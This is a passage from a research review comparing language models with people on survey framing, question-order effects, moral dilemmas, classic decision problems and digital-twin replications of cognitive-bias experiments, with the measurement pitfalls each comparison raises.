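Few of these studies measured models and people on exactly the same material. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) did so with an experiment on news frames. American respondents had rated federal spending in five areas, such as crime and health care. Some first saw a news-style frame about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, while a control group saw none.

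This is framing in a looser sense than in the disease problem, where both groups read about identical outcomes. A news frame can contain a reason to change one's mind, so a shift may be partly a sensible response to new content. Comparing people and models is still informative because both received the same frames.

The researchers had language models play 400 respondents for each of the four frames. A plain persona gave the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology in a few sentences. The researchers also designed new personas that added the person's values, interest in politics, and disagreements with others who share their politics. They generated these additions at random, and no persona contained a real person's answers to the survey.

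The table gives the average effect of a frame on spending in the area it addressed, measured in standard deviations of the human control group's answers. The last two columns compare all twenty combinations of frame and spending area with the human results. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the effects in the model and in people.

| Respondents | Effect | Effect ratio | Correlation with the human pattern | Typical error |
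|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 1 | | |
| Qwen3.8-27B, plain personas | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, new personas | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, plain personas | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-26B, new personas | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations raises the share of people above the old midpoint from 50 to 54 percent, and a shift of 0.64 raises it to 74 percent. Someone who tested a message on the plain Qwen personas would conclude that it persuades a large part of the public, when it actually persuades very few people.

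Yet the correlation is high, at 0.85. Correlation measures whether larger effects in one set go with larger effects in the other, regardless of the scale of either set. Suppose three frames shift people by 0.12, 0.03 and −0.02, and shift a model by 0.72, 0.18 and −0.12. The correlation is exactly 1, although every effect in the model is six times as large as in people. It would also be 1 for any other positive multiple.

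The two measures can therefore rank models differently. With plain personas, Qwen had the better correlation, but Gemma had the smaller typical error, meaning its estimates of the effects were closer to the human ones. Qwen would be the better choice for finding out which frame has the most influence on which issue.

Dividing Qwen's effects by 6.3 would keep the good pattern, but it works as a correction only if the factor is known in advance and stays the same. In this experiment the factor differed between the two models, and it ranged from 5.4 to 7.2 when Bang and colleagues adjusted Qwen's answers in various standard ways. Estimating it also requires the human results that the simulation was supposed to replace.

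Bang and colleagues partly explain a related problem, which is that their plain personas followed the party line much more closely than real people do. A real respondent has views on health care before reading a news item about it, whereas a plain persona has little besides its demographics and party, so it seems plausible that the frame has more influence on the persona's answer. The new personas, which had more specific views, did react less, though their longer prompts may also have diluted the frame. Their framing effects were still three to four times too large.

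Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared models with people on a survey experiment about how accurate people think information is. They turned each human observation into a prompt and analyzed the models' ratings the same way as the human ratings. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the sizes of those effects varied by model and did not consistently match the human results.

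*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) presents evidence that a model whose answers look realistic overall may still get the effects wrong. The paper compared how closely simulated answers matched the spread of human answers with how accurately the simulations estimated the effect of an intervention. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two was near zero, and choosing prompts for realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. This is probably because an effect is a difference between two conditions. If a model's answers are 5 points too high in both conditions, the errors cancel, but if they are 5 points too high in one and 5 points too low in the other, the estimated effect is off by 10 points.

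A model may also have information about a human bias without reproducing it. *Bias Cascade* (2026) scored how well simulations with the model GLM-5.3 replicated known effects. The initial score was 0.453. Adding background material did not improve it, and adding the model's own earlier answer about the effect raised it only to 0.520. The choice of model and small changes in the instruction assigning the role made a substantial difference. The number of simulated participants did not, which makes sense if the errors are systematic.

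### Question order and the QQ equality

The order of the questions can matter, as well as the order of the answers. Kang reports the results of a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Gallup asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

| Politician | Called honest when asked about first | Called honest when asked about second |
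|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each politician's rating moved toward the other's, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points in the first answers to 3 points in the second. People apparently carried something over from the first question.

A less obvious regularity appears when one counts how often a person gave the two politicians different answers. This happened in 22.1 percent of cases in one order and 22.5 percent in the other. Researchers call the underlying prediction the QQ equality, short for quantum question:

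q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

Probability theory doesn't require q to be zero, since different people answer the questions in each order, but Wang and colleagues found it close to zero in 72 data sets, most of them from national surveys. The equality gets its name from a theory of question order that uses mathematics from quantum physics and predicts that q is zero without any adjustable parameters.

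An ordinary process can produce it too, as Kang proves. Suppose that a share r of people repeat their first answer to the second question, and everyone else answers the second question as if it had come first. Let a and b be the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first. The second answer can differ from the first only among people who do not repeat, so in either order

P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

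Swapping a and b leaves the expression unchanged, so q is zero, but the individual ratings still shift. With r at 0.4, Gore's rating after the Clinton question would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68, or about 61 percent. Clinton's rating after the Gore question would be 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or about 57 percent. Both are close to the real figures.

Repetition still does not explain order effects in people well in general. It predicts larger order effects when the answers to the two questions differ more, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). The equality therefore cannot be used to identify what produces an order effect.

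The QQ equality is still an attractive test for models. An effect ratio needs human answers to the same questions in both orders, but the QQ equality gives a human benchmark even for new questions, which is a q near zero. It might also detect when a model matches the average human shift but relates the two answers differently than people do.

### When a model is nearly certain

Kang applied this test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with public weights. The 18 question pairs were ten from historical surveys, three versions of those with the names changed in case the model had memorized the results, and five new ones. For each pair, Kang asked the first question and recorded the model's probabilities for the two possible answers. He then continued the conversation twice, once with each answer, and recorded the probabilities for the second question. He multiplied the probabilities along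 each path to get the probability of each combination of answers, then repeated the procedure with the questions in the other order.

With a tolerance of 0.02 for q, five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. Kang puts little weight on that count because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that the model gave one answer more than 99 percent probability at over half of the measured points. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs he tested that way were saturated.

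Saturation hides small wording effects, just as an interface feature barely changes the labels when one response is far ahead. If a new wording lowers a model's score for "yes" by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, a model that started at 99.3 percent yes falls only to 98.2 percent, and an experimenter who samples 25 answers would almost certainly miss the change. If another wording lowers the score by 10, the same model falls to 0.7 percent yes.

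One question pair in Kang's results showed no order effect to three decimal places. In another, the probability of answering yes to one question changed by 99 percentage points depending on whether it came first or second. The ratings in the Clinton-Gore poll moved by only 7 and 8 points.

A human population seldom behaves like either extreme, because its members differ. A change of order influences many people slightly but changes the answers only of those who were nearly undecided, so the total moves by a few points. A near-certain model is more like a single respondent with a firm answer, and asking it a thousand times repeats that answer instead of sampling a thousand people's opinions.

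Averaging over questions can hide differences between a model and people. If a model reverses its answer completely on 2 of 18 questions and does not move on the other 16, its average shift is 11 points. If people shift moderately on many questions and also average 11 points, the effect ratio is 1, even though the model does not resemble them on any question.

The QQ test can go wrong in a similar way. On one pair of questions, the model always answered no to both when B came first. When A came first, it answered yes to both with a probability of 39 percent and no to both otherwise. The two answers matched each other in both orders, so q was zero and the model passed, even though question order changed the probability of a yes by 39 percentage points on each question.

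Even the 39 percent is partly an artifact of the answer labels. The model had to answer A or B, and Kang ran the pair twice, swapping which letter went with which answer. The shift was about 68 points with one assignment and 9 with the other. On a different pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 describes neither set of answers. A researcher who had used only one assignment would have reported a large violation and wrongly assumed it was stable.

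Saturation may also explain some findings that look like robustness. Rupprecht and colleagues counted a model as fully robust on a question if changing the prompt left the distribution of its 25 answers exactly the same. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often met this standard on more than half of the questions, while the smallest Llama model met it on fewer than 5 percent. But larger models also repeated their answers more when the prompt stayed the same. A model that gives the same answer all 25 times both before and after a change counts as fully robust, even though the change may have brought it much closer to switching.

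Kang tested one 4-billion-parameter model in one format and does not claim that all models are saturated. Bang and colleagues found the opposite problem with their larger Qwen model. Two answers drawn from the same persona fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 15 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the kind of persona and adjustment. People who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides in 8 percent of cases. Gemma's answers were much more consistent, and most types of Gemma persona switched sides less often than people did.

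The amount of variation thus depends on the model and the format, and researchers can also change it. When Bang and colleagues made the plain Qwen personas answer more consistently, the average effect of a news frame rose only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.73 standard deviations, but the typical error across all twenty combinations rose from 0.48 to 0.70. Making a model's answers more consistent can evidently distort its reactions even when the average effect hardly changes.

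How researchers record a model's answers affects how closely they match human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities were much closer to the distribution of human answers than ratings rounded to a single point. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that the measured similarity between models and people also depends on whether researchers take the model's most likely answer or draw one at random, and on whether the model answers directly or reasons first.

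If a saturated labeler supplies soft labels like those of Lee and colleagues, a pair that divides people evenly could be labeled 0.99 to 0.01, and a change of wording could reverse those numbers. Kang recommends checking the spread of a model's answers before treating its probabilities as a distribution of opinions, and swapping the answer labels to see whether the results hold. Drawing more samples from the same model would not solve the problem. He suggests that mixing personas or models could supply some of a population's variety, but his own persona test shows that this variety has to be measured.

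## Classic decision problems and moral dilemmas put to models

Opinion questions seldom have a logically correct answer, but some combinations of answers to the classic decision problems are logically inconsistent. A person may like or dislike a gamble, but accepting it under one description and refusing it under another is inconsistent. Researchers have put many such problems to language models, usually without assigning a persona. AI labelers are also normally given a task without a persona.

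### Gambles described as gains and as losses

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models sixteen problems from the psychology literature. One is a pair of choices that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first, a person has been given $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person has been given $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first and the gamble in the second.

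Adding the initial gift to each outcome shows that the two choices are the same.

| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |
| Loss | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, gives every final amount a value u and weights it by its probability. Preferring the certain option in the gain version means that

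u($1,500) > ½ u($1,000) + ½ u($2,000)

Preferring the gamble in the loss version means the left side is smaller than the right. No set of values can satisfy both inequalities, however much or little the person dislikes risk.

Bini and colleagues called a model's answers human-like if they matched this inconsistent majority pattern, and rational if the model chose the certain option both times. They classed everything else as "other", including consistently choosing the gamble, so "rational" here means both consistent and cautious.

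The researchers tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and put each problem to each model 100 times. Six problems were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to conclude from a small sample. The table shows results for the largest recent model from each company.

| Model | Preference problems with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief problems with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
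|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer or larger models gave more human-like answers to preference problems and more rational answers to belief problems. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference problem, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief problems, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. The trend on belief problems is better supported, because Haiku and Opus differ by only one preference problem.

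If the pattern applied to labeling, more capable labelers would make fewer factual errors but show more human construction effects in matters of taste. The pattern provides little evidence about anchoring of tastes, though, because the researchers' anchoring problem involves estimating a percentage and counts as a belief problem. It is therefore closer to the question about African countries than to the one about the keyboard.

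The counts also don't measure how large a model's effect is relative to the human effect. If 60 percent of people are inconsistent, a model that gives the majority's inconsistent pair of answers in 60 of 100 runs reproduces the effect, and one that gives it in all 100 amplifies it. Both count as mostly human-like.

Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. This made answers to both kinds of problem modestly more rational. Versions of the instruction that included further useful information did not reduce the biases.

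All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend on preferences may not have continued. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent comparison of 20 models in risky choices. Conversational models chose differently depending on whether the choice was presented in terms of gains or losses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed no such difference in the settings tested. A developer therefore needs to know both how new a labeler is and whether it is a reasoning model.

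### Doing nothing and answering "no"

People tend to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares this bias in people and models using moral dilemmas.

In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) describes a paper with four studies. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes two further comparisons with 474 and 491 people, the second of which used everyday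 dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

People showed omission bias in the moral dilemmas, and the models showed more. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for the problems about helping others, such as whether to quit a job one hates that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but more than 99 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, a difference of about 50 percentage points that was almost absent in people.

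The models also tended to answer "no". Suppose someone on an important call has a roommate with a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead. On the everyday dilemmas, this kind of rewording produced an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The model-to-human effect ratios are about 2 to 7, but the human gap is so small that the figures in points are more informative.

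In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to investigate where both biases come from. The version trained only to predict text showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both. Further training does not always produce the biases, so chatbot training is the likelier source.

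This comparison covers only one family of models. A model trained only to predict text can also answer almost at random, which would hide any bias it has. Still, the result is consistent with the early survey experiments, in which training on human feedback made models more sensitive to changes that people ignore.

This result seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' guess that human feedback makes models more human-like on preference problems. Both could be right, because counting majority answers doesn't show whether a model's bias is as large as the human one or larger.

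Human feedback could also make a model tend to answer "no" even though no labeler wants that. A labeler who reads a well-argued "no" to one question cannot know that the model would also answer "no" to the opposite question. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of model responses are not enough to detect such biases.

### The verdict, the word and its place on the page

A model may answer "no" to a moral dilemma because that is its verdict, because it favors the word "no", or because it favors the second option, which is usually "no" in a prompt that asks for "yes or no". Huang (2026) separated these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, totaling 1.35 million trials.

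In each dilemma, one course of action follows cost-benefit reasoning, for example by harming one person to save several. Huang asked whether the model approved of this course or whether it opposed it. A model can therefore endorse the course by answering "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second, and a consistent model endorses it equally often either way. The difference is

d = P(endorses, when "yes" endorses) − P(endorses, when "no" endorses)

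A negative d means that the answers lean toward "no". Huang measured d once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first, then split it:

position effect = ½ (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

word effect = ½ (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 with "yes" first, which is nearly the largest magnitude possible. This would result, for example, if the model endorsed the course of action 5 percent of the time when that required answering "yes" and 96 percent when it required answering "no". The model leaned toward the word "no" (a word effect of −0.70) and toward whichever word came last (a position effect of −0.21). Together, these effects imply that d was only −0.49 with "no" first.

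The word effect could still reflect a reluctance to approve, since "no" is both a word and a rejection. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which answer. With letters and positions balanced, any remaining lean is toward affirming or rejecting what the question proposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment. A positive value means the model tends to affirm, whether the question asks if it approves or if it opposes.

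| Model, without reasoning | d with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models had the largest differences in the study, but their verdict attachment was indistinguishable from zero. They leaned toward a word and a position on the page rather than toward rejection. The exact figures for both models are less certain because their data are incomplete. Luna would pass the usual test, in which the experimenter reverses the question and compares the answers, yet it had the largest verdict attachment. The lean also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numerals or symbols. It is closer to human acquiescence than to the "no" tendency that Cheung and colleagues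 found. With ordinary words, an opposite pull toward the word "no" may have cancelled it.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects more than others. It brought Sonnet 4.5's difference 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's difference hardly changed with more reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement the usual test would not have detected.

Huang also addressed saturation. He measured each model's view of a dilemma separately, from ratings on numerical scales, and then fitted the yes-or-no answers with

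P(endorses) = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's view, from −1 to 1, m is how far the form of the question shifts it, and s is how gradually the answers switch sides as the view changes. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model is undecided, with θ at 0, reversing the question moves its endorsement from 88 to 12 percent. If θ is 0.8, endorsement stays above 99 percent whichever way the question is asked. A set of one-sided dilemmas would therefore make a very susceptible model look robust.

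Huang found that models could have small average effects for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was undecided on nearly all the dilemmas and still hardly moved, so it really was robust to the choice of word. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and in the fit its small average came from two large effects in opposite directions.

This analysis supports the finding that rewording can reverse a model's moral answer. The answer format measurably affected all 23 configurations in at least one way, although a few of these effects may be due to chance because Huang did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The analysis does not support the general claim that models are inclined to reject proposals. Where the lean toward "no" was strongest, models favored the word itself rather than rejection, and several of the newest models leaned toward affirming. The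 models that Braun tested similarly leaned toward "no" in English, whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that earlier conclusions about models' moral views depended on how the options were presented. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers.

Huang did not retest the models from 2025, so the causes of their "no" tendency remain unknown. His study also included no human participants or untuned models, so it neither supports nor weakens the comparison with people or the evidence about chatbot training.

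*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models for omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios, written with a language model's help. In one pair, a friend is either waiting for permission to put down an injured deer or about to do so unless stopped. A model that neither gives permission nor stops the friend has chosen inaction both times, even though the friend kills the deer in only one version. Eight models did this in 6 to 55 percent of pairs, and the larger model in each family did it less often. But inaction always meant answering "no", so a tendency to answer "no" would produce the same result. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but chose to intervene in both versions of 23 percent of pairs, so a low omission rate did not mean that its answers were consistent.

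These scenarios were difficult by design and had no human answers. Omission bias also depends on how researchers use a model, since digital twins (models that answer as particular people) showed almost none on a question about vaccination.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a simpler change of wording, from "should" to "should not". They asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements worded each way about 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. They counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action.

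Four small models with public weights supported the action 24 percent of the time under "should" and 77 percent under "should not", meaning they disagreed with about three quarters of the statements under both wordings. The large commercial models mostly shifted less, but agreement among them fell from 73 to 59 percent when "not" was added. A developer who uses agreement among several AI labelers as a sign of quality could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the wording.

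Someone who thinks an action is permissible but optional can disagree with both the "should" and "should not" statements without contradiction. Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the models' full responses to check for this position, and only 1 of 198 took it.

The same check showed that the agree-or-disagree format overstated support for the actions by 38 percent, because hedged or undecided responses were counted as taking a side. In 13 percent of the responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. An LLM judge could not replace the human readers, because it also classified undecided responses as taking a side.

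This matters for preference labels because many labeling tasks do not allow a tie. Huang found a partial remedy by having models answer in free text and using other models to classify the decisions. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the response committed to a decision. The classified decisions matched the models' numerical ratings fairly well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The models' judgments were evidently fairly stable but distorted by the yes-or-no format, though undecided responses remained hard to recognize.

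### The same shift from different causes

Even an effect that matches the human one in size and direction may have a different cause in a model. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) examined this in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, using 12 models and 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts included a cue before the choice that usually makes people think of a purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter. For example, the buyer had earned a small reward and felt like a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason.

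Every model chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, as people do. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it after the pleasure cue. A researcher who recorded only the choices would have concluded that the models are sensitive to context in the way people are.

The theory that Sun and colleagues use to describe people makes a more specific prediction. A buyer values a product at

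value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

A pleasure cue makes people care more about quality relative to price. To test whether models do the same, the researchers raised the premium product's price in small steps, up to double, and separately varied its description. They then measured how strongly the models' choices responded to these changes after each of five kinds of cue. They did this for the ten models whose probabilities they could read, giving 50 combinations of model and cue.

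Only 13 of the 50 combinations (26 percent) showed both more sensitivity to quality and less sensitivity to price after a pleasure cue, as people do. Another 12 percent showed the reverse of both, and 62 percent matched people on one feature but not the other. No model matched people on all five kinds of cue. Every model did respond to higher prices and better quality in the expected direction, so the choices were not simply erratic.

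A cue's effect on choices can look the same in a person and a model even if the two weigh quality and price differently afterward. Suppose, as an invented example, that a premium jam scores 20 points higher on quality than another jam and costs $4 more, and that the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in their values into the probability of choosing each. The cue makes a person reweigh quality and price, whereas in the model it adds a fixed 0.8 to the value of any premium product and leaves the weights unchanged.

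| | Weight on quality | Weight on price | Fixed addition | Chooses premium at $4 more | Chooses premium at $10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the cue | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 45% | 12% |
| Person, after the cue | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0 | 65% | 43% |
| Model, after the cue | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 65% | 23% |

At a price difference of $4, the cue moves the person and the model by the same amount, so the effect ratio is 1. At $10, it moves the person by 31 points and the model by 11, so the ratio falls to about 0.4. An experimenter who tested only the $4 pair would have no reason to expect this drop.

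The same difficulty arises with a reward model, which has to score responses that no labeler has seen. It scores them using the trade-offs that the labels imply, for instance between brevity and completeness. Labels from a model could match human labels on the tested pairs and still lead the reward model to learn the wrong trade-off for other pairs.

Sun and colleagues did not give the 140,000 choices to people, so "human-like" here means consistent with the theory and with earlier consumer research. Some cues also contain relevant information, since it is sensible to choose a better jam for someone who wants a treat. Others, such as paying with a gift card, are closer to pure framing, and those had the smallest effect (a 36 percent increase in premium choices, against 248 percent for the treat).

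The cues had the most influence where a purchase could plausibly be judged either way, much as labels are easiest to sway on close calls. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the influence, and reasoning sometimes increased it. Reasoning models are therefore immune to gain and loss framing but not to context in general.

### Problems that models have already read about

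Many of these problems are famous. A model's training data probably includes the disease problem, the usual human answers and a textbook explanation of them. The model may therefore repeat the published result, and a developer would learn little from that about how it labels an unfamiliar pair of responses.

The objection is most serious for studies that find human-like answers to problems in their original wording. Bini and colleagues used such problems, and larger models presumably memorize them better, which is another possible explanation for the trend on preferences. Memorization could also explain some amplified effects, if a model trained on reports that most people choose one option always chooses it. But it cannot easily explain a model-only effect such as the "no" tendency, because there is no human result to repeat. The objection is also weaker for studies with new material, like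 the everyday dilemmas and the product choices.

Two recent experiments tested the objection by comparing original problems with altered ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested one model, Jev. In the altered framing problem, the model chose the certain option all 1,000 times, whether the prompt described gains or losses. Describing the outcomes as losses did lower the probability it assigned to the risky option, by about 11 points on average, but this is the opposite of how people respond and of how the model responded to the original problem. This reversal is what one would expect if the human-like result depended on familiar material, although a single altered problem may differ from the original in other ways.

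*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no framing effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B when the prompt did not mention one, because the model nearly always chose the certain option. When the prompt named the framing effect, a human-like effect appeared, and it was larger on an unfamiliar scenario than on the classic one. A model that was merely reproducing the published percentages should have shown the larger effect on the classic scenario. The model may instead have used general information about how framing effects work to produce one because the prompt suggested it, or it may have detected that it was being tested. The experiment used only one scenario of each kind and could not distinguish between these explanations.

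The result from the prompt that didn't name the framing effect is more relevant to AI labelers, because a labeling prompt would not normally name one. It is also harder to interpret, because the model was saturated.

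## Models imitating individual people in bias experiments

Most of the comparisons so far are between a model's answers and the average answers of a group of people. A digital twin is a language model that is given one real person's earlier answers and asked to answer new questions as that person. Each of its answers can be compared with that same person's answer, so a difference between twins and people cannot come from sampling different kinds of people.

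### The same people, asked twice

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025. The first three waves contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, mental ability and economic preferences, along with sixteen classic bias experiments and a set of purchase decisions. The fourth wave repeated the experiments and purchase decisions about two to four weeks after people first answered them. In eleven of the experiments, each person saw one version of a problem and the researchers compared groups; the other five had no separate groups. Each person got the same version in the fourth wave as before.

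The repetition provides two benchmarks. The first is the size of the human effect, measured twice in the same people. For example, 45.1 percent refused a risky vaccine the first time and 44.8 percent the second. The second benchmark is how well people reproduce their own answers, which sets a realistic limit on how well a twin could match them.

To make the twins, Toubia and colleagues put a person's answers into a prompt, leaving out the experiments and purchases, and had GPT-4.1-mini answer those as that person. They scored each answer with

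accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

A twin scores 0.83 if it answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5, but on a yes-or-no question it can only score 1 or 0.

People matched their own earlier answers with 81.72 percent accuracy, and the twins matched people's answers with 71.72 percent accuracy. Toubia and colleagues divide the second figure by the first and report that the twins reach about 88 percent of human repeatability. That ratio overstates the twins' performance because random answers already score 59.17 percent. The twins score 12.55 points above random answers, which is 56 percent of the 22.55-point margin people achieve when matching their own answers. Accuracy stayed between about 68 and 72 percent with a larger model, with step-by-step reasoning, and with additional training on 500 of the participants.

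Nobody saw both versions of the framing problem, so the data can show whether twins match the average framing effect, but not whether the twin of an easily swayed person is also easily swayed.

### Sixteen effects in one set of twins

The human participants showed nearly all the published effects in both rounds. The twins fully reproduced eight of the sixteen, six of them in the experiments that compared groups. Toubia and colleagues mainly report whether the twins showed each effect, not how large it was. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, later calculated the effect sizes from the twins' published answers.

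The table gives these sizes in standard deviations. Human effects are shown as positive numbers, so a negative number means the twins shifted in the opposite direction. The last column is the twins' effect divided by the human effect.

| Experiment | What people did | People | Twins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Favored the gamble more when the text described losses | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
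| Selling and buying prices | Asked more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.8 |
| Linda problem | Rated "feminist bank teller" likelier than "bank teller" | 0.79 | 1.88 | 2.4 |
| Relative savings | Were readier to drive to another store when the discount was a larger share of the price | 0.97 | 2.22 | 2.3 |
| Myside bias | Were readier to ban a German car in the US than an American car in Germany | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
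| Anchoring | Gave higher estimates of the tallest redwood after a higher number | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Outcome bias | Judged a decision to operate more favorably when the operation succeeded | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.0 |
| Allais problem | Chose differently in two forms that expected utility theory treats alike | 0.53 | no shift | 0 |
| Less is more | Rated a gamble as more attractive when it included a possible loss | 0.74 | −0.24 | −0.3 |
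| Sunk cost | Planned more purchases when they had already spent money | 0.62 | −0.91 | −1.5 |
| Base rates | Thought a man likelier to be an engineer when his group had more engineers | 0.85 | 3.85 | 4.5 |

One model, imitating one group of people, reproduced some effects, amplified others, erased others and reversed at least one. Wang and colleagues divided each group's shift by the variation within that group, so the ratios don't compare the sizes of the shifts exactly. If the twins vary half as much as people do, a framing effect of 0.94 in twins equals only 0.47 human standard deviations, and the ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The high ratios are probably too high, but the difference in variation cannot explain the missing or reversed effects.

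Some of the original verdicts also read differently given the effect sizes. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reproduced anchoring on the height of the tallest redwood. The effect was in the same direction as the human one, but only about an eighth as large. They also count "less is more" as reproduced, while Wang and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. That experiment had three questions, and the two teams may have used different ones.

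The twins showed no effect on a second anchoring question, about the number of African countries in the United Nations, because 98.8 percent of them gave the correct answer, 54.

In the original 1973 base-rate study, the bias was that people largely ignored how many engineers the group contained. The people in this sample took that number into account, and the models imitating them gave it much more weight. The models therefore amplified the human effect, which made their answers less biased.

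In the five experiments without separate groups, the twins fully reproduced two effects, including false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. They showed almost none of people's reluctance to accept a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of people refused it, compared with 4 percent of twins.

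### The verdict depends on the model

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the sixteen experiments with the same participants' data and six other models. They compared each model with the people in the sample rather than with the original publications. The table shows half of the experiments and adds Toubia and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1-mini.

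| Effect | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen 2.5 Max | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V3-0324 | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sunk cost | reversed | reversed | reversed | reversed | reversed | reversed | yes |
| Outcome bias | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Allais problem | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
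| Less is more | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Refusing the vaccine | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
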